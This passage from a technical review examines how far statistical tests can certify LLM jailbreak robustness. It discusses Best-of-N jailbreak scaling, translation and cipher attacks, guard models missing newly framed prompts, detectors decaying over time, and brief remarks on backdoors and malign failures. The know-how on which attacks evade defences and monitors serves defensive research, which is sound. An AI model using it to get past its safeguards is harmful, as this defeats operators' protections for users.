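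These figures apply to an attacker who will accept any harmful answer. An attacker usually wants the answer to a particular request, and P(F) does not determine how hard that is to get. Suppose one assistant has a 0.1% chance of answering any given harmful request each time it is asked, while another always answers one harmful request in 1,000 and always refuses the rest. Both have the same average failure rate under P. A persistent attacker can eventually get an answer to any request from the first assistant, but to only one request in 1,000 from the second.

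Real models seem to fall between these extremes. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) studied Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker makes random changes to a refused prompt and keeps submitting new versions until one works. The largest experiment tested 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The HarmBench judge classified only 0.3% of the smaller model's responses as unsafe, but it found at least one unsafe response for all but five of the requests. When a second judge also had to classify a response as unsafe, the rate was 0.12%, and 39 requests had no response that counted as unsafe.

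The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K would have predicted even more success for the attacker. If every request had a 0.12% chance of being broken on each attempt, the probability that any of the 400 would remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts each would be only about 0.25%. The 39 unbroken requests are therefore strong evidence that some requests were much harder to break than others. Such differences always lower the share of requests that an attacker breaks in a given number of attempts below what the average rate predicts, because further attempts on an easy request add nothing after the first success.

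Biroli found that the success rates of individual requests roughly follow a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. In the fit for the smaller model and the HarmBench judge, a typical request succeeded on about 0.15% of attempts. A request two standard deviations harder succeeded on about 0.014% and would take around 7,000 attempts on average to succeed.

Earlier work reported that attack success follows a power law. In the version that Biroli tests, the share of unbroken requests is proportional to K^(−ν), where K is the number of attempts and ν is a fixed exponent. With ν at 0.25, ten times as many attempts would cut the unbroken share by a factor of about 1.8. Biroli found that the exponent rises with the number of attempts. For the larger model and the HarmBench judge, it rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000. If the rise continued, making ten times as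 many attempts from that point would cut the share by a factor of at least 4.5. A defender who fits a power law to the first hundred attempts will therefore tend to underestimate a persistent attacker. When Biroli's own law was fitted to the same first hundred attempts, its average error in predicting the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts was about 5% to 23%, depending on the model and judge. The power law's average error ranged from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 20.

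The absolute success rates are less reliable than the shape of the curve, because Biroli chose the strength of the random changes so that the typical rate would fall between 1% and 5% under a more lenient judge. Most of the experiments added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which an outsider cannot do through a chat window. Results from random changes to characters, tested on the smaller model, fitted a law of the same form. The models are small, the requests are all in English, and the law does not describe attackers who learn from each reply.

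The judges may also have missed most of the harmful responses. Biroli read a sample of responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, and counted a response as harmful if it gave even part of the requested content. By this standard, 79% of the sampled responses that HarmBench had flagged were harmful, as were three of the 96 that both judges had passed. Both judges passed 3.8 million of the 4 million responses. If 3% of the passed responses were harmful, they would outnumber all of HarmBench's flags by about ten to one. Three cases are a weak basis for this estimate, but even at 1%, the low end of Biroli's confidence interval, the ratio would be more than three to one.

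### Adding attacks to the certified distribution

Testers can put attacks into P, which works well up to a point. Suppose the company rebuilds P from ten kinds of prompt, each with a probability of 10%, and again gets no failures in 3,000 draws. An attacker can make any one kind at most ten times as common, so the ratio formula limits the failure rate to 1% for every mixture of the ten, and the company doesn't need to predict which kind the attacker will prefer. This limit holds for all ten kinds at once with 95% confidence, without a correction for making ten separate claims.

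This advantage quickly disappears when techniques can be combined. If P gives each of the 1,023 combinations of ten techniques the same probability, a certified failure rate of at most 0.1% over P limits the failure rate of any single combination only to 102%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 307,000 draws without a failure, which is feasible with an automatic judge but expensive with human judges.

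Within each kind, the guarantee also assumes that the attacker picks prompts the same way the testers did. If the testers translated a fixed list of requests into Zulu, the guarantee covers only those translations. An attacker who tries many phrasings and keeps the one that works is drawing from a different distribution of Zulu prompts, so the ratio within the kind can again be enormous.

Developers can include an adversary in training too. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used an adversary to generate training examples to improve worst-case performance. They tested this on the task of generating text that avoids describing injuries. This approach can shrink F, but any kind of failure the adversary misses will be absent from both the training data and a certified distribution built from the same search.

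### Harmful behaviour may rely on familiar computations

Another reply looks inside the network. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, an online discussion, takes up an argument that Paul Christiano made in 2018 about what he called malign failures. In these, a system continues to act competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. The argument has three steps:

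1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network only by adjusting computations that affect its results on the training data.
2. A part of the network that never or hardly ever does anything on the training data therefore cannot become intelligent.
3. A competent failure needs intelligence, so it must use computations that training has exercised, though under different conditions.

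If this is right, researchers might find the mechanism behind a malign failure by examining the network's internals on ordinary training data, without having to guess the input that triggers it. A tester who samples only outputs would have to guess that input.

The argument fits what experiments have found about jailbreaks such as Base64, which rely on abilities from pretraining. However, Christiano distinguished malign failures from benign ones, in which the system performs badly in a new situation or an outside attacker exploits it. He did not think it necessary, or perhaps possible, to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Most jailbreaks are benign in this sense, even though the answers may be dangerous.

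Participants in the discussion accept part of the reasoning but reject the stronger conclusion that a model too far from its training data to behave well would also be too confused to behave intelligently. One agrees that any working machinery must be active during training but points out that it may serve a different goal in a new situation. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization and have produced it in simple environments. The same participant sees little hope of detecting an arbitrary backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off, before seeing an example of the trigger. Another notes that the abstractions that alignment relies on may break down sooner than those that important abilities rely on, which is close to mismatched generalization.

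Christiano's argument therefore gives a reason to study a network's internal computations, but it does not provide a numerical estimate of Q(F). Knowing that an attack must use familiar abilities rules out few attacks when those abilities include reading, translating and programming.

### Attackers with limited means

Real attackers have limited time, money and knowledge, so assuming that they can put all of Q on F may seem too pessimistic. Some limits support a guarantee. Suppose the company closes an account after ten harmful requests. At the certified rate of 0.1%, an attacker who draws those requests from P has at most a 1% chance of success per account. With a hundred accounts, the chance could be as high as 63%.

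The weak point is the condition that attackers draw their prompts from P. An attacker who already knows about Zulu needs only one attempt, and one who brings a prompt developed on another model may also need only one. An attacker may have no skill if someone else has published the prompt.

An assumption that the attacker has limited means is useful only if it restricts something the defender can check or enforce. The defender can limit the number of attempts per account, for example, and this restricts the attacker at least if new accounts are difficult to open. A perturbation guarantee restricts the number of altered characters, but nothing forces an attacker to stay within that limit. Researchers can also restrict how far an attack may shift a model's output probabilities.

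### A statistical model of jailbreaking

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, take the last of these approaches. They split each prompt into a concept, which is the information requested, and a query, which is the wording around it. In "Tell me how to make a cake", the concept is the cake tutorial. They make three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which responses are possible, and the query changes only how probable each one is.
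- Safety training makes harmful responses less probable without removing them from the set of possible responses.
- The attacker keeps the concept but can change the query, and in this way can shift the output probabilities by a distance of up to ε towards harmful responses.

A jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of the harmful responses reaches a threshold p. The threshold can be low, since an attacker needs only about 1/p attempts to get one of those responses.

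Queries don't have to resemble anything in the training text. Su and colleagues give the example of a question about James Bond followed by a string of random symbols. No collection of text contains that prompt, but people can understand it, and the theory assumes that language models respond sensibly to such prompts too. The theory therefore includes attacks that have zero probability under the pretraining distribution.

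The theorem concerns the models that a training procedure might produce. For one harmful concept, it states that the attacker can jailbreak a model drawn at random from these with probability at least

1 − γ · (1 − Φ(a)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The proof uses the largest-ratio bound again, but for models instead of prompts. With n possible responses, a model's output is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. Let V be the share of all such lists that are safe and stay safe after any shift of size ε. Training makes some of these lists more likely than a uniform random choice would, by a factor of at most γ. The proportion of trained models that resist the attacker is then at most γ · V, so the attacker can jailbreak at least 1 − γ · V of them. The term 1 − Φ(a) is an approximation of V, and a increases with ε and with the number of harmful responses.

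V can be extremely small. Su and colleagues argue that harmful responses come in far more versions than the refusals developers can write, so a list chosen at random would nearly always give the harmful responses too much probability. But developers do not choose models at random, and if training puts every model out of the attacker's reach, γ · V is at least 1 and the theorem implies nothing. Su and colleagues acknowledge this by requiring that the trained models are not concentrated in an extremely safe area. Safety training is supposed to put models in that area, so their heading "Jailbreak is unavoidable" overstates what the theorem proves.

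The normal approximation is also inaccurate far out in the tail, which can make the published formula badly wrong. With 1,001 possible responses, of which 501 are harmful, p at 10%, and an attacker who cannot shift the output at all (ε = 0), the exact value of V is about 10⁻²²⁴, but the approximation gives about 10⁻³⁸⁸. If training spreads the models evenly over the safe lists, every model is safe and γ is about 10²²⁴. The exact binomial expression in the paper's appendix then correctly gives a jailbreak probability of zero, while the published formula gives almost 100%.

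The assumption about ε matters more in practice. The theorem takes ε as given, but ε is how far a change of wording can move a model towards a harmful answer, which is much of what an evaluator wants to know. An evaluator would have to estimate ε by attacking the model, and would underestimate it if the search missed a strong attack.

A pretraining theorem in the same paper shows how much weaker a limit on average error becomes for a small part of a distribution. If prompts with harmful concepts make up a share α of the training distribution, the limit on a model's average error for them is 1/α times the limit for all prompts. Su and colleagues cite an estimate, which they consider far too low, that 0.2% of the documents used to train Llama 2 were harmful. At 0.2% the factor would be 500, so the overall limit would have to be below 0.2% to imply anything about harmful prompts.

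Su and colleagues also used the theory to propose a change to preference learning that makes safe responses more probable. On one benchmark, the average success rate across ten attacks and the unmodified requests was 37.0% with their change, compared with 42.0% with the usual method. This suggests that enlarging the safe region helps, but the experiment did not estimate γ or ε, so it does not test the theorem.

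## Testing a defence on kinds of attack it was not trained on

The company can find out how its assistant handles a cipher that is missing from the pool by sending it some requests in that cipher, but it cannot calculate this from a formula. Such a test is evidence about unfamiliar attacks only if the defence was not trained on that kind of attack, and several published tests do not meet this condition.

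### Holding out whole kinds of attack

Developers usually test a trained system on examples that they set aside at random. If some of the examples are in Base64, this puts Base64 requests into both the training set and the test set, so the test measures how well the defence handles new requests in a familiar form. To learn about unfamiliar forms, testers have to set aside every example of a kind:

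1. List the kinds of attack that the developer used to train the defence, to choose between versions or to set its thresholds.
2. Keep one or more whole kinds out of all this work.
3. Once the defence is fixed, write new prompts for the kinds held out, along with new prompts of familiar kinds for comparison.
4. Try several attacks on each harmful request, and count the request as broken if any of them succeeds. Report how many attempts each attack made.
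5. Send harmless requests in the same unusual forms and count how many the system refuses.

A request counts as broken if any attack succeeds, because the attacker chooses the method. If two attacks each break 10% of requests, together they break between 10% and 20%, depending on how much they overlap. The test needs harmless requests because a defence could otherwise pass by refusing everything in Base64.

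The number of kinds of attack limits what such a test can establish. Suppose a defence resists ten kinds it was not trained on, with thousands of prompts of each. If the ten kinds were drawn independently from all those an attacker might use, the clean-sample formula would give a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, on the share of kinds that break the defence. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 kinds, and adding prompts within each kind would not help. Real tests establish even less, because testers pick kinds they have already heard of instead of drawing them at random.

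Testers who have only ten kinds of attack can train a defence on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have left out each kind once. This evaluates ten slightly different defences. The developer will probably release an eleventh, trained on all ten kinds, which leaves no unfamiliar kind to test it on. The results are therefore evidence about the training method more than about the released defence.

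A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. If it includes a low success rate for a list of known jailbreaks, that figure is hard to interpret unless the developer also states whether it trained the model on those jailbreaks or on others of the same kinds.

### Guard models on new prompts

Public test prompts are a particular problem because any developer may have trained on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on about 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The most accurate model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

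These accuracies count harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and the two sets have very different mixtures. Judging by the category counts, the public set contains 500 harmless prompts and the new set only ten. A guard that allows almost everything will therefore look much better on the public set. Young also gives each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, from which one can estimate how many harmful prompts it caught in each set:

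| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard did get worse on the new attacks. LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta, caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its fall seems to come entirely from the mixture of prompts. This undermines the paper's claim that every model did substantially worse on new attacks.

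Even for Qwen3Guard, the newness of the prompts may not be the main cause. Many of the new prompts hide the harmful purpose behind a business or research setting, while the public ones tend to be blunt. In one, a self-described vendor employee asks how to access the vendor database. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but letting this question through is a different mistake from allowing a request for malware. Young wrote the new prompts expecting such framings to work, and acknowledges that this may have biased the results. The paper suggests that some models may have trained on the public prompts, but says this cannot be proven. Adding new prompts in the same blunt style as the public ones would have helped to separate these explanations, since only prior exposure to the public prompts would make a model do worse on the new ones.

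Two guard models also answered the request instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Testers should count these responses separately, because writing harmful text is a worse failure than missing an attack.

### Detectors as attacks change

A defence can also become outdated as attackers share new prompts. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and the researchers sampled these for each day according to their popularity at the time.

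A detector was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. A bound on the miss rate that was correct in the first month could therefore have been badly wrong by the end of that period.

A detector retrained every week without new human labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. Each week's detector labelled the incoming prompts, and the researchers trained the next one on those labels as if they were correct. This self-training caught as many jailbreaks as retraining with true labels. It worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for the old detector to recognise most of the new ones. When the researchers started with only one week of labelled data and allowed 1% false alarms, self-training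 caught 97.5%, slightly fewer than the fixed detector's 98.0%.

The data make gradual change more likely. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks reuse 76 templates, with a different harmful request inserted each time. Once a template has appeared, the next week's detector can learn it and catch later uses.

Piet and colleagues then tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of attack that never appear in the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN, both automated methods. They combined 24 GCG strings and 32 AutoDAN strings with 50 harmful requests each. The detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts that led to harmful output and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did. Its 99.7% record over ten months of real changes was therefore not a guide to how it would perform on a new kind of attack.

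Their other method, active monitoring, did much better on these attacks, catching 79% for GCG and 51% for AutoDAN. It starts from prompts that have already produced a harmful response. A language model separates the jailbreak from the harmful request, and the system then tries the same jailbreak with ten other requests, each about a different type of harm. If the responses cover at least five types, it flags the jailbreak. The wording of the attack matters less because the method tests whether the attack works.

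Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts to new attacks. It cannot prevent the first harmful response, and it misses jailbreaks that work for only one request. It also relies on a moderation tool to recognise harmful output, so an answer in cipher might well go undetected.

### Training on prompts sampled from a model of language

Retraining leaves a defence one step behind the attackers. Hu and colleagues try to generate the missing prompts in advance. Their argument concerns two averages of the robust loss, the worst loss that any permitted change to a prompt can cause:

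- The population risk is the average over prompts and harmful answers drawn from q, the true distribution of natural language.
- The empirical risk is the average over D, the training examples.

Developers want a low population risk, measured over all the prompts a model might receive, but they can only minimise the empirical risk, measured on the training set D. Earlier adversarial training concentrated on finding the worst change to each prompt in D, and Hu and colleagues think it neglected natural rewordings that are missing from D.

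To widen D, they use a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can continue a prompt with an answer but cannot easily work backwards. A diffusion model learns to fill in gaps anywhere in a text. Given a harmful answer with a gap before it, it can propose prompts that might have led to that answer. The method, called distributional adversarial training or DAT, has four steps:

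1. Take 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, each with an answer that complies.
2. For each answer, have the diffusion model generate 1,000 prompts.
3. Send these prompts to the model that needs protection, score its responses with a language-model judge, and keep the 16 most effective prompts for each request. This gives 1,600 training prompts.
4. Train on these prompts while altering their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model.

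In the last step, the training algorithm searches for a change δ to the embeddings that raises

log π(y | x + δ) − log π(refusal | x + δ),

which makes the harmful answer y to the prompt x more probable relative to a refusal. It then adjusts the model to lower the same quantity. A penalty keeps the model's responses to ordinary conversations close to what they were before.

### The theorem and its assumption

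Let the surrogate risk be the population risk with the prompts drawn from the diffusion model instead of from q. The theorem assumes that the robust loss always lies between −M and M. It also assumes that, averaged over harmful answers, the total variation distance between the diffusion model's prompts for an answer and the true ones is at most ε. It then states that

|population risk − surrogate risk| ≤ 2Mε.

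For each harmful answer, the proof uses the same total variation inequality that extended the company's bound from P to Q. The factor here is 2M because the loss has a range of 2M. Averaging over the answers gives the result.

The usefulness of this limit therefore depends on ε, which Hu and colleagues do not measure. If ε is 0.1, the two risks can differ by up to a tenth of the loss's range. If ε is close to 1, the limit is close to 2M, which is the most that any two averages of such a loss can differ. A value near 1 is quite plausible, because two distributions over long texts can assign very different probabilities to particular texts even when samples from both look natural.

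The surrogate risk is an average over everything the diffusion model might generate, but training uses only 1,600 prompts, which the researchers selected for their effectiveness. The theorem also does not limit the difference between the loss on those prompts and the surrogate risk, so a low training loss does not guarantee a low surrogate risk.

Even with a tiny ε, the theorem would concern an average over natural language. A rare kind of prompt, like the Zulu requests in the company's pool, barely affects that average even if it succeeds every time. Hu and colleagues deliberately focus on this average because they want to spend a limited training budget on the prompts most likely to occur naturally. That is a sensible way to reduce ordinary failures, but it does not limit what an attacker can find.

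### What the results show about unseen kinds

Hu and colleagues tested DAT on 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark. They compared it with several earlier defences:

- Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the embeddings in the same way but uses a fixed set of prompts.
- Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the numbers computed in the network's inner layers.
- MixAT combines altered embeddings with GCG strings.
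- Circuit breakers retrain the network's internal representations so that harmful ones lead to a refusal.

The attacks were GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, repeated sampling with the original request, and prompts from the diffusion model. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B. It omits repeated sampling, which succeeded on at most 2% of requests against DAT and the earlier forms of adversarial training. The last column gives the share of harmless requests the model answered in a test for excessive refusals.

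| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| Diffusion prompts, no altered embeddings | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
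| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Testing CAT, LAT and MixAT only with GCG would have given attack success rates of 4% to 9%, but prompts from the diffusion model succeeded on 77% to 94% of requests against the same three defences. DAT lowered the any-attack rate to 36%, and to 18% on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, where the best earlier method reached 75%. DAT also made Llama3-8B refuse substantially more harmless requests. The model answered 46% of them after DAT, down from 66% before, and CAT caused the same drop.

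However, DAT trains on prompts from the same diffusion sampler that produces the strongest test attack, so its result against that attack measures robustness to new requests in a familiar kind of attack. CAT, LAT and MixAT were not trained on this kind of attack. The comparison would be fairer if DAT were also tested on a strong attack of a kind it was not trained on.

DAT has no clear advantage over MixAT when the diffusion prompts are excluded. Together, the four remaining attacks must succeed on 8% to 18% of requests against DAT and 4% to 10% against MixAT, depending on how much the individual successes overlap. On Qwen2.5-14B, the ranges are 5% to 8% for DAT and 5% to 7% for MixAT. The paper uses past-tense questions and translations to motivate the method but does not include them among the attacks. Testing on them would take little effort and be much more informative.

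The table includes some results for kinds of attack that a defence was not trained on. Training on diffusion prompts without altering the embeddings cut the success rate of diffusion prompts from 98% to 23%, but cut the rate for Best-of-N only from 99% to 88%. CAT, which trained only on altered embeddings, eliminated successful Best-of-N attacks but barely affected diffusion prompts. Protection carried over well to some kinds of attack and hardly at all to others, and a tester could not have predicted which from the defence's training method.

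When Hu and colleagues increased the number of training prompts per request from one to 16, the success rate of diffusion prompts fell from 54% to 22%, though the figure for 16 prompts in the main results is 32%. They also found that training on the 16 most effective prompts left the model robust for 78% of requests, against 39% for the 16 least effective. They conclude that the training prompts must represent natural harmful language well. A simpler reading is that effective attacks make better training material, since the prompts were selected for effectiveness and not for how natural they were.

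### Training a model to treat a jailbreak like the plain request

Another approach, consistency training, teaches a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the plain version of the harmful request, which most models already refuse. In the older form, the developer collects the model's refusals of plain requests and fine-tunes the model to give the same refusals to the corresponding jailbreaks.

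Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model learn from its own current responses instead. They keep a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The model in training, the student, responds to the jailbreak, and for each token t of that response they compute

log π_student(t | jailbreak) − log π_teacher(t | plain request),

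with both probabilities also depending on the tokens already written. Training lowers the average of this difference, so that the student learns to avoid responses the teacher would have been unlikely to give to the plain request. This only works if the teacher refuses that request to begin with.

The researchers trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests with jailbreaks from PAIR, then tested them on 100 different requests, also with PAIR jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded on 32% to 38% of requests against the original models and on at most 1% after the training. Because the test used the same kind of attack as the training, the result provides no evidence about attacks that use ciphers, translations or poems.

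Han and colleagues also ran a stronger test, using an adaptive attacker. For each defended model, they trained a separate language model to write jailbreaks, rewarding it for eliciting more harmful responses. This attacker succeeded on about 97% of requests against the original models and about 1% or fewer against those with the new training. This is strong evidence that the defence works against the kinds of attack this attacker could learn to write in a fixed number of training steps. The attacker could in principle have discovered a cipher, but reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already tends to do, and a small model asked to reword requests rarely answers in cipher.

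The paper gives three different figures for how often this attacker succeeded against the older form of consistency training. The abstract implies 13% of requests, the introduction gives 87%, and the results section gives an average of 5%. The 5% figure fits the results for individual models, which were 12% and 4% for the two Qwen3 models and close to zero for gpt-oss-20b. If 5% is correct, the new method is only modestly more robust. Its advantage in usefulness may matter more, since the older method reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit scores on three tests of general ability. A model damaged that badly could appear robust because it can no longer give a useful answer to any request.

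### Whether robustness to familiar attacks predicts the rest

Holding out kinds of attack would matter less if robustness to familiar attacks reliably predicted robustness to others. There is good evidence that it does for image classifiers, at least for ranking them. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 706 models built to resist adversarial examples, under 23 changes in the source or quality of the images and six unfamiliar types of attack. Robustness on familiar data and attacks had a strong positive linear correlation with robustness on unfamiliar ones. *RobustBench* (2020) earlier found a similar pattern with variants of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

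Robustness to familiar attacks can correlate strongly with robustness to new ones even when models lose much of their robustness under the new attacks. If every model kept exactly a third of its robustness under a new attack, the correlation would be perfect, but a model that resisted 90% of familiar attacks would resist only 30% of new ones. Li and colleagues found a severe loss, and used the linear relationship to predict that existing methods were unlikely to achieve high robustness on unfamiliar data. In-distribution results can therefore help a buyer choose between similar models, but they do not establish that any of them is safe enough.

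Rankings can also change as inputs become more unusual. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one image model's advantage over another may disappear when the same type of shift becomes only slightly stronger. It also reports that CLIP models, large models trained on images and captions, could lose disproportionate accuracy under even a mild shift if that type of shift was rare in pretraining. Language models can be just as uneven, as with Claude 2's results for Python and Go in the code experiment by Ren and colleagues.

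The direct evidence for language models is weak. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of two Llama 2 models and Mixtral 8x7B on deliberately altered text and on two datasets they assumed were unfamiliar to the models, product reviews and medical diagnoses. They applied two methods meant to improve robustness and checked whether accuracy on the two types of test rose and fell together. The relationship was neutral for the smaller Llama 2 model, negative for the larger one and positive for Mixtral.

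These differences could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues had only three or four results per model on each dataset, and rescaled them so that the worst became 0 and the best became 1. With three results, only the middle one can vary. The negative result for the larger Llama 2 model comes largely from one method, which lowered its accuracy on one set of altered text from 77.4% to 58.3% while raising it on product reviews from 75.7% to 80.5%. None of the tasks involved refusing harmful requests, so the study has little bearing on jailbreaks.

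The Llama3-8B results from Hu and colleagues are more relevant, though seven versions of one model are too few for a reliable estimate. The correlation between the success rates of GCG and of diffusion prompts is about 0.02 across all seven versions, but about 0.6 without the two versions trained on diffusion prompts. The relationship seems to depend on which attacks the developers trained against. A correlation among existing models may therefore not hold for a new defence, particularly if its developer trained it on the attacks that the buyer is using to predict the rest.

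## Rejecting prompts unlike the familiar ones

Since robustness to familiar attacks is a poor guide to robustness against new ones, a defender might do better not to judge unfamiliar prompts at all. The company could do this with a selective classifier, which may abstain instead of giving an answer. This filter would label prompts that resemble its training examples as harmful or harmless, and refuse any others or pass them to a person. It wouldn't have to decode a new cipher, as long as it detected that the prompt was unlike its training examples.

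Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee for this approach that holds even if the attacker chooses inputs freely, however far they are from the training examples. The proof requires a fairly simple type of classifier, so it does not apply to language models in practice, but it shows what abstention can achieve and what its drawbacks are.

### Why abstention alone is not enough

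No guarantee can hold for arbitrary inputs unless the model can abstain, because the training data may not determine the correct label of an input unlike any in it. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 could not have learned the signs of COVID-19.

If a classifier's rejection rule is fixed in advance, an attacker can still repeat any mistake the classifier makes on inputs it accepts. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore use a transductive setting, in which the classifier receives the incoming examples, without their labels, before it rejects any. A thousand copies of one input are suspicious as a group, even if each would look normal on its own.

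The simplest illustration uses points on a line. Each input is a number, and the harmful inputs are those inside some unknown interval. If the training examples include harmful numbers, the correct label is uncertain only in the gap on each side, between the outermost harmful example and the nearest harmless one. The filter avoids all errors by rejecting inputs that fall in these two gaps.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, all harmless. They divide the line into 1,001 gaps, and the interval must lie inside one gap, since otherwise it would contain a training example. The filter counts the test examples in each gap, rejects all the examples in any gap that holds more than k, and labels the rest harmless. All its errors then fall in a single gap with at most k test examples, so it makes at most k errors.

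With k = 20 and 1,000 test examples, the error rate is at most 2%, whatever the attacker sends. If the attacker sends 500 copies of one harmful number, the filter rejects the gap that contains it. If the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, the chance that any gap holds more than 20 of them is below 0.05%, so the filter will almost certainly reject nothing. Without access to the test examples, a filter would have to reject every gap, and therefore nearly all ordinary inputs, or risk accepting the gap that contains the interval.

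An attacker could also make this filter needlessly reject about 19% of ordinary inputs by placing 21 numbers in each of the 47 gaps where those inputs are most common. A higher k would reduce these rejections but allow more errors.

### What the theorem bounds

The general method, called Rejectron, works for any class of classifiers with limited complexity:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
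2. Find another classifier c in the same class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test examples not yet rejected. "Many" means more than a share ε of the whole test set.
3. Reject every input on which c and h disagree, then repeat from step 2 until no such c exists.

The proof assumes that the correct labelling rule f belongs to the class and h fits the training data perfectly. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test set, f would qualify as c, so the procedure would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it will rarely reject new examples from the same distribution.

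Suppose that n training examples and n test examples come from P, and that an attacker who knows h replaces any number of the test examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors on the altered test set is at most ε, and so is the share of the original test examples that the filter would reject, where

ε = √(2d · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n.

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures a class's complexity as the largest number of inputs its classifiers can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because an interval can cover any selection from two points but cannot cover the outer two of three points without the middle one. At 95% confidence, ε is about 21% for 1,000 examples and 2.7% for 100,000.

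The theorem doesn't limit how many of the attacker's examples are rejected, so the filter may reject every unfamiliar input. If the test examples come from a distribution Q, their rejection rate is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. For an attacker who writes only in Zulu, that distance is 0.99999, so the filter could reject everything the attacker sends without violating the theorem. Customers who send requests from only half of the pool have more protection, because no request becomes more than twice as common and their rejection rate therefore at most doubles.

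The limit on errors is a share of the whole test set, which is a serious weakness when an attacker needs only one harmful answer. With 100,000 examples, a 2.7% limit allows about 2,700 errors. Under the theorem, an attacker can't fill the test set with successful attacks, but a few attacks hidden among ordinary requests could all succeed.

### A sharper bound

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assign a cost to abstention. Each error costs 1 and each abstention costs α, a fixed amount that is normally much smaller. Their method considers every classifier in the class that fits the training data, any of which might be correct. It then chooses where to abstain so that the average cost is as low as possible in the worst of these cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost is at most

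α · (share of test examples the attacker changed) + (2d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

The first term is the loss the filter would have if it knew which examples the attacker had changed and abstained on those. The second is about 0.075% for intervals with 100,000 examples at 95% confidence, compared with the 2.7% that Goldwasser's bound allows for errors and, separately, for rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their rate, which is proportional to the square root of d/n, was the best possible when a learner must limit both errors under Q and rejections under P. Kalai and Kanade avoid that limit by counting abstentions on the actual test examples rather than rejections under P.

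If the test examples come from Q, the average loss is at most α times the total variation distance, plus 2d · log₂(3n) / n. For the Zulu attacker, this bound is slightly more than α, the loss from abstaining on every prompt. The formulas that extended the company's certificate to this attacker gave a failure rate of 100%. A filter with this guarantee could instead turn nearly all the attacks into refusals. The defender would have to set α low, because an average loss of 0.1 could mean errors on a tenth of the prompts. With n = 100,000, an α of 0.001 keeps the expected error rate for intervals below 0.2%.

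Kalai and Kanade also give a tighter version for moderate shifts. For any k of at least 1, the expected cost is at most

α · Σ max(Q(x) − k · P(x), 0) + 2dk · log₂(3n) / n.

The sum is the probability under Q in excess of k times the probability under P. For customers who use half of the pool, it is zero at k = 2, so the bound adds nothing for abstention and its second term doubles. In the interval example, this gives a limit of about 0.15%, compared with 5.1% from the total variation version with α at 0.1.

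### Why these theorems do not cover language models

The bounds are informative only if the number of examples is much larger than d, and d is enormous for large neural networks. Suppose d were a million, which would be small for a network with billions of parameters. Under Goldwasser's formula, reaching an ε of 1% would take about 800 billion labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. Under Kalai and Kanade's, about 7 billion of each would bring the second term down to 1%.

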